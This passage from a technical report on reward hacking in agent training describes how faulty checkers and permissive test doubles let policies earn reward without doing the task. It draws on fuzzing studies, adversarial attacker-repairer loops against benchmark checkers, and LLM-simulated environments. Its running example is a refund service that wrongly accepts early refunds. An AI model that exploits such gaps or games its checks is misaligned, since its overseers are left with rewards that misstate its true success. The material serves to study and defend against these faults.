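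Mutation testing, which Zhu and colleagues used on Java programs, plants small faults to see whether the tests detect them. Developers could delete the delivery rule from a correct refund double and run the contract tests. If the tests still pass, they would also pass for a double that never had the rule. In a training environment, the developers should then run the checker on a rollout with an early refund. If the checker gives a reward, only the double enforces the delivery rule, so that rule needs the most careful tests.

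Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed checkers for mathematics answers, tool calls and short Python programs. Ray wrote a strict version and a deliberately faulty version of each checker, then altered answers in known ways and compared the two versions' decisions. This is fuzzing rather than mutation testing because Ray altered the answers, not the checkers. The tool calls scheduled events, sent emails or ran searches, and errors in them included wrong tool names, wrong values and duplicate fields.

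Over ten runs, the faulty checkers accepted 83 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers, 87 per cent of the wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Ray also added the checks for tool calls one at a time:

| Check added | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields only | 437 |
| Correct tool name | 374 |
| Correct argument values | 187 |
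| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Exactly one object in the right format, with no other text | 0 |

The drops are all close to 62 or three times 62, which suggests that Ray generated about the same number of calls for each kind of error. The large drop for argument values may mean only that this check covers more of the chosen kinds of error. The crude refund double is at the top of the table because it requires only an order number and an amount. Comparing the arguments with the correct ones would catch a wrong amount, but a developer would still have to add the rules that depend on the order's state.

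Ray then measured how quickly a search could find a wrong answer that earned a reward, using only the reward and not the checker's code. For tool calls, it succeeded within two attempts in 98 of 100 trials, and for mathematics in 94. Within four attempts, it succeeded in every trial. It found no exploits in the strict checkers. The search did not need to be sophisticated, because if a checker accepts 87 per cent of wrong calls, at least one of two random wrong calls will be accepted about 98 per cent of the time.

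In another experiment, Ray kept the successful exploits and altered them further. After one round, the faulty checkers accepted all the new cases and the strict ones rejected them all. This kind of fuzzing imitates selection pressure because it generates new cases from those that have already exposed a weakness. A fuzzer for the refund double could start from one early refund that the double accepted and try other amounts and delivery states.

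Ray also used reinforcement learning to train a very simple policy that chose among ready-made answers, with one adjustable number per answer setting how often it was chosen. When the faulty tool-call checker supplied the reward, the policy ended with a perfect average reward of 1.000, but the strict checker accepted only 17.8 per cent of its answers. When the strict checker supplied the reward, both figures were 91.6 per cent. The results for mathematics were similar.

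These experiments show that fuzzing can find such faults with little effort and that a reward can reinforce them. They don't show how common the faults are in real environments. The tasks were tiny, Ray planted the bugs, and the policy could choose only from a fixed set of answers. The training involved no language model. The training experiment also used the strict checker as its standard of correctness, so it would not have revealed an error in the checker.

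### Agents that attack and repair a checker

Language models can replace the fixed rules a fuzzer uses to alter its inputs. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents working in a loop. An attacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task, a repairer changes the checker to block any attack that succeeded, and a solver checks that the task can still be done honestly. The experiments used checkers rather than doubles of a service, and they didn't train a policy.

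The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then tested the repaired checkers with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On KernelBench, where programs for graphics processors must be both correct and fast, publicly known exploits succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts before the repairs and in none afterwards. The success rate of attacks that the stronger model devised fell from 76 per cent to zero. The repairs were only partly effective on 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, where the success rate fell from 50 to 39 per cent for known exploits and from 39 to 17 per cent for the stronger model's own attacks.

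The KernelBench tasks share a checker, so the repairers could share their changes, much as teams can share a fake. When the attackers couldn't read the checker's code, known exploits still succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts after separate repairs, but only 6 per cent after shared repairs.

In a follow-up, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved the checker into a separate environment that received only the agent's output files. They then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, using a small OpenAI model, and tested the result with Claude Opus 5 and two other models. Opus 5 had these success rates:

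| State of the checker | Attacks without hints | Attacks after reading the checker | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Also repaired once, using up to 15 collected attacks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Repaired repeatedly instead | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Repeated repair worked better than a single repair because blocking one exploit often left another open. It was less effective on 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated environments, where the success rate of Opus 5's attacks without hints fell from 90 per cent but was still 35 per cent.

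Success rates of 12 or 35 per cent would be worrying in training, since the shortcut in the late-parcels example started at a share of 1 per cent and took over. But the researchers told the attackers to cheat, and an agent in training gets no such instruction. It does make thousands of attempts, though, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing the repairs as the policy improves but leave using their method during reinforcement learning to future work.

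For the refund double, an attacking agent would look for forbidden refunds that earn an "ok", and a repairing agent would add the missing rules. Both studies used a language model, at least for some tasks, to judge whether an attack was a genuine exploit. Developers of the refund double have an advantage because they can test whether the real service accepts the same call.

### The cost of strictness

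An agent can't exploit a checker or double that rejects everything, but it can't learn anything from one either. Ray compared two open-source mathematics checkers on 100 answers, 60 of which counted as wrong. The more permissive one, math-verify, accepted ten of the wrong answers, all of which gave the right number in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker built on the mathematics library SymPy accepted none of them, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, while math-verify could read 90. Neither checker rejected any of the 40 correct answers, so the stricter checker's inability to read some answers would be a problem only if a model wrote correct answers in a format that the sample didn't include.

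In the same comparison, a third tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. It looked perfect because the sample contained no correct calls. A fuzz test of a refund double therefore needs plenty of valid refunds, including some with amounts in cents, partial payments and unusual but permitted dates.

Zhong and colleagues saw a more serious case on KernelBench. To save time, they had replaced the solver there with one stored solution, which didn't use the standard method for submitting such programs. The repairers blocked that method without noticing, so the final checker rejected every honest attempt by the test models. One repairer corrected the mistake, but the next updates from the shared collection overwrote the fix. After the fifth round, the checker accepted 5 per cent of known exploits and no honest solutions. When the researchers relaxed the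 excessive rules, it accepted 98 per cent of honest solutions but also 41 per cent of the exploits. From the eighth round on, the relaxed checker blocked every attack in the tests while still accepting honest work.

On Terminal Bench, the solver, a language model, attempted each task afresh, but the share of honest attempts that succeeded still fell from 76 to 65 per cent. Zeng and colleagues kept the loss to about two points by adding two further safeguards. An agent reviewed each repair for changes to the task's requirements, and the system replayed known good solutions. Without any of these safeguards, honest success fell to 71 per cent, while attacks without hints became only slightly less successful.

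Replaying old solutions did not always catch a faulty repair. In one task, the repaired checker accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the solver then produced a new valid one that needed a file the checker no longer received. The system rejected the repair, and the repairer restored the file while keeping the new protection. The equivalent for the refund double is to replay past legitimate refunds after each new rule and have an agent handle some new complaints. The real service's test mode can be used to check which refunds the double should have accepted.

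## Which testing rules mislead the builder of a training environment?

Most advice on writing test doubles covers what to leave out, what to check and when to make repairs. It depends on the program under test continuing to make the same kinds of calls however the double replies. An agent in training changes its calls in response to the replies, so five sensible testing rules can mislead the person who builds its environment.

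### As faithful as the test needs

Trenk and Bly say a fake needs perfect fidelity, but "only from the perspective of the test". Their example is a fake for a hashing service, which turns any input into a short code. Tests seldom depend on the exact code, only on different inputs getting different codes, so the fake can use any method that does this. Similarly, if a test checks only that the shop emails the customer after a refund, a refund double without the delivery rule is faithful enough.

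The rule works in testing because the test's author chooses the calls and so knows which parts of the service matter. In training, the agent chooses the calls, and a detail the builder considered irrelevant can affect the reward. Suppose the builder numbers the refundable orders from 1 and all others from 1,000. An agent can then learn to refund low-numbered orders without looking anything up.

Trenk and Bly also say that a fake can usually ignore latency, the time a service takes to reply. But if a real lookup takes eight seconds and the double replies instantly, an agent may learn to check 20 old orders before each refund, which would keep a live customer waiting for almost three minutes. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists latency among the features that simulated environments often model poorly. It gives a general warning, not a measurement,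 that such gaps can lead agents to learn policies that fail in real environments.

For training, the better standard is that the double should match the service on every call that could change a rollout's reward, including calls that no sensible employee would make. The builder can still leave out much of the service, such as how it stores its data.

### A harmless default

Test authors often let a double return a default value for calls that are irrelevant to the test. Mocking frameworks do this automatically. Mockito, which Google uses for Java, returns false, zero or an empty value from any unconfigured function, whereas Python's unittest.mock returns an object that counts as true. The difference rarely matters, because the test's result doesn't depend on those values.

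An agent may earn reward from a call even if the builder doesn't care about it. Suppose the refund double includes a voucher function that no task requires and that returns "ok" by default. If the checker accepts a voucher as compensation, the agent can close every complaint with a single call.

The builder can remove such functions from the agent's list of tools, although the agent then gets less practice in choosing the right tool. If the functions stay, the environment should treat a call to one as an unsupported feature and exclude the rollout from the update. The builder should count the excluded rollouts, because they don't receive the negative advantage that a failed attempt would, and an agent that often fails could therefore drift towards unsupported calls.

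### Coverage and average error

A test double is complete for a fixed program if it handles every call the program makes. But a builder's list of expected calls usually comes from employees' logs or an early version of the policy, and during training the agent can start making calls that aren't on the list. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes "hallucination drift" in simulators based on language models, where the simulated replies diverge from those of any real environment when an agent explores states absent from the simulator's training.

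An average error rate is also weak because it depends on the mix of calls. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven large language models a tool's code, its current data and a call, and asked them to predict the reply and any changes to the data. The models got the resulting data right at least 99 per cent of the time for calls that should change nothing, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time for calls that should change something.

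Three quarters of the calls in this benchmark change data, and the best model scored 42 per cent overall. If an agent made nine lookups for every refund, the same simulator would score about 92 per cent. Neither average would show that most of the errors occur on the calls that move money.

Some of these errors are harmless, because the benchmark requires an exact match and a model can't predict a timestamp without running the code. But an agent could exploit others. Liu and colleagues looked at calls that should have changed at least three values but left the simulated data wrong. For four of the models, the reply was still exactly right in 50 to 64 per cent of these cases. A simulated refund service might therefore confirm a refund correctly without reducing the amount that remains refundable, and then accept a second refund.

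The models did better at refusing to act. All seven models left the data unchanged on the 20 calls that should have failed. The sample is small, though, and the models could read the tool's rules in its code, which a simulator of another company's service usually can't.

Simulators can also be too strict. The simplest simulator in *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal apps, often rejected valid calls because it had invented constraints. In the arithmetic experiment, systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, while systematic false acceptances could destroy it. An average of both kinds of error is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a double is.

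Error rates can also change with the agent. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model producing the answers became stronger. The builder should therefore measure wrong acceptances separately for each of the service's rules, focus on the worst result, and repeat the measurement on calls from the current policy. Lost updates are simpler to fix. Some environments in the *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* survey already store the state in an ordinary database, so the language model doesn't have to keep track of it.

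### Waiting for a later test

Trenk and Bly note that tests with doubles often need support from larger tests that use the real component. This is good advice for a program because a faulty line of code doesn't get worse before the larger test runs. But a habit in a policy can grow with every update, and removing it then takes further training or a return to an earlier copy of the policy.

The later test must also include the right cases. Suppose it has 50 complaints. In 47, the customer is owed a full refund, and in the other three the parcel is still in transit. An agent that refunds everybody passes 94 per cent of the test.

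Instead, the builder can run the agent against the service's test mode at regular intervals during training and compare its success there with its success against the double. In the late-parcels example, measured reward always exceeds true success by the shortcut's share of rollouts, which is 7% after 50 updates and 17% after 75. With 200 complaints in each environment, a difference of 17 percentage points is more than three times the standard error, so the builder would probably notice the problem while the agent still handled half its complaints correctly.

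Some of these rollouts could also supply rewards, but there is no standard proportion to copy. In the arithmetic experiment that alternated between two checkers, the share of correct rewards needed to prevent damage varied with the fault.

### Repairing what somebody reports

Engineers usually repair a test double after a failure turns up in an error log or a customer's complaint. When a double wrongly returns "ok" in training, the simulated customer thanks the agent and the average reward rises. This looks like progress, so nobody reports a failure.

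Gupta and Joshi describe two training runs in which this kind of progress was misleading. Measured reward and true success began to diverge after about 250 updates with a rule-based logic checker, and after about 450 with a language-model judge. A builder who saw only the faulty checker's rewards would not have noticed either divergence.

Builders therefore have to investigate successes as well as failures. In the first 100 updates of the late-parcels example, the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.74, while the share of rollouts in which the agent looks up the order falls from 99 to 64 per cent. A builder who tracked both figures would have reason to ask how the agent was earning more reward while looking up fewer orders.

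The builder can also add complaints for which no refund is due, and investigate any refund on them that earns a reward. Another check is to compare the double's refusal rate with the real service's. If the real service refuses 3 per cent of comparable calls and the double hasn't refused one in 10,000, the double is probably missing a rule.

### Training with a language model as the office

A builder does not need a perfect copy of the real service. Doubles are used because the real service is unsuitable for practice. Some agents have learned a lot from rough imitations.

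*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* introduces Simia, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate the software in OfficeBench. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate simulated solutions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning for 64 updates on one-app tasks, in either the real software or the simulation, and tested it on tasks that involve two or three apps.

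| Training | Success with two apps | Success with three apps |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning in the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Better error messages may explain part of the difference. In the researchers' example, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while the simulation's message identified the conflict between the agent's plan and a lunch break. The agent then changed the plan and earned the reward. The simulation helped here by giving a more informative refusal, the opposite of a permissive "ok".

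The instructions for the office simulation told o4-mini to reject calls with the wrong app, an unknown action or missing parameters. The same model assigned the rewards, so the two training runs may have differed in grading as well as in error messages.

Simia also has a customer-service simulation, in which o4-mini makes up a reasonable result if a correctly formatted tool call has no matching result in the example conversation. This lenient default could let a forbidden refund through, but o4-mini also had the shop's rules and was instructed, when grading, not to reward an agent that broke them. Reinforcement learning in this simulation raised scores on τ²-bench by about 1 to 3 points. The researchers did not compare it with training in the real customer-service environment.

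### Training with invented tools

In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented the tools as well. Their system, SynthAgent, used a large language model to write 15,096 tasks with about four fictional tools each. The model then removed important details from the requests so that the agent had to ask a simulated user for them.

A smaller model simulated the tools. To keep the replies consistent, it reused an earlier reply whenever the agent made an equivalent call in the same task. But if this rule is taken literally, an agent that looked up an order before and after a refund would get the same answer both times.

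The reward for a rollout was

$$R = I \cdot \frac{N+Q}{2},$$

where $N$ is the share of subgoals that the agent completed and $Q$ is the share of the required questions that it asked the user. The factor $I$ is 0 if the agent did anything the task forbids and 1 otherwise.

Lyu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on these tasks together with about 4,000 mathematics and search problems. They tested it on two tool-use benchmarks, τ²-bench and the multi-step part of BFCL. Both benchmarks simulate the tools with working programs instead of a language model.

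| Training | τ²-bench, airline | τ²-bench, telecoms | τ²-bench, retail | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| With tool tasks, no details hidden | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| With tool tasks, details hidden | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Practice with the simulated tools added little unless the agent also had to ask for missing details. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 tasks, using a much larger model to simulate the tools didn't improve the results. Either these tasks didn't need a better simulator, or the larger model had similar faults. Lyu and colleagues stated in an early version of the paper that the small models outperformed larger ones, but in the conference version they claim only that the small models perform comparably to some larger models in certain domains.

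The paper describes no rules for when the simulated tools should refuse a call. Instead, the agent loses reward for forbidden actions. In one task, the agent must not send recordings longer than 90 seconds to a transcription tool. The tool receives only the recording's address, and its description mentions short clips but no limit, so the simulator would probably be permissive and transcribe a three-minute recording. The judging model should then give the rollout a reward of 0.

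Simia and SynthAgent are evidence against the idea that any gap in a double ruins training. They don't refute the narrower claim about permissive doubles, because neither compared a permissive tool with a strict version of the same tool. Both also had some protection against shortcuts. Simia's office simulation rejected several kinds of invalid call, and SynthAgent's reward penalised forbidden actions. SynthAgent also gave every task its own set of tools, so an agent had little chance to use the same gap repeatedly. The Simia run was also short, and in the late-parcels example the shortcut would make up only about 12 per cent of rollouts after 64 updates.

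### Three questions about a gap

A builder who can't repair every difference between a double and the real service has to decide which ones matter most. Three questions can help:

1. Can the agent reach the difference?
2. Does the difference raise the agent's reward?
3. Does the same trick work on many tasks?

This test is an inference from the evidence, and no published experiment appears to have tried it on doubles. The first two questions follow from the equations for how a shortcut spreads, since training can make an action more common only if it occurs and earns more reward than honest work. The third comes from comparing the word "python", which earned a reward on every sum, with the weak programming tests, whose gaps differed between exercises.

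Here is the test applied to three flaws in the refund double, assuming that the checker relies on the refunds the double has recorded:

| Flaw | Can the agent reach it? | Does it raise the reward? | Does it work on many tasks? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer is called "Test Customer 7" | Yes | No | No trick to repeat | Low |
| There is no rate limit | Only with many rapid calls | Only if extra calls help | Possibly | Medium |
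| The double accepts refunds for undelivered orders | Yes | Yes | Yes, on most late-parcel complaints | High |

The customer's name would matter if it revealed the right answer, for instance if only customers with such names were entitled to refunds.

The missing rate limit is harmless when an agent makes three calls per complaint. But suppose the double did reject excessive amounts, and the agent looked for the right one by requesting 60 euros, then 59, and so on. It would reach 50 on the eleventh call. If the real service allowed only ten calls a minute, it would interrupt the agent just before that call, while the double would let it continue.

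Accepting early refunds is the most urgent flaw unless the checker has the correct final state of each order. In that case, an early refund earns no reward, so the answer to the second question becomes no.

The first question requires caution because a model can still reach a rare trigger during training. Egashira and colleagues observed that training can collapse even when the checker's false-positive rate starts very low.

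The answer to the third question depends on the agent as well as the double. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 1 on a share $m$ of complaints and 0 on the rest, while careful work earns an average of 0.6 on all of them. An agent that used the trick on every complaint would gain only if $m$ were greater than 0.6. An agent that could recognise where the trick works could use it only there and gain even if $m$ were tiny, though it would have fewer opportunities to learn the trick. A narrow gap may therefore be safe with a weak model but not with a stronger one.

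A builder should repeat the test after each repair, because closing the gap that earns the most reward can make another gap the agent's best option. The test also measures only what an agent can gain from a flaw, so it misses flaws that keep the agent from learning something. If the live refund service returned a rate-limit error in 5 per cent of tasks, the double should sometimes return one too, even if leaving it out never earned the agent extra reward.
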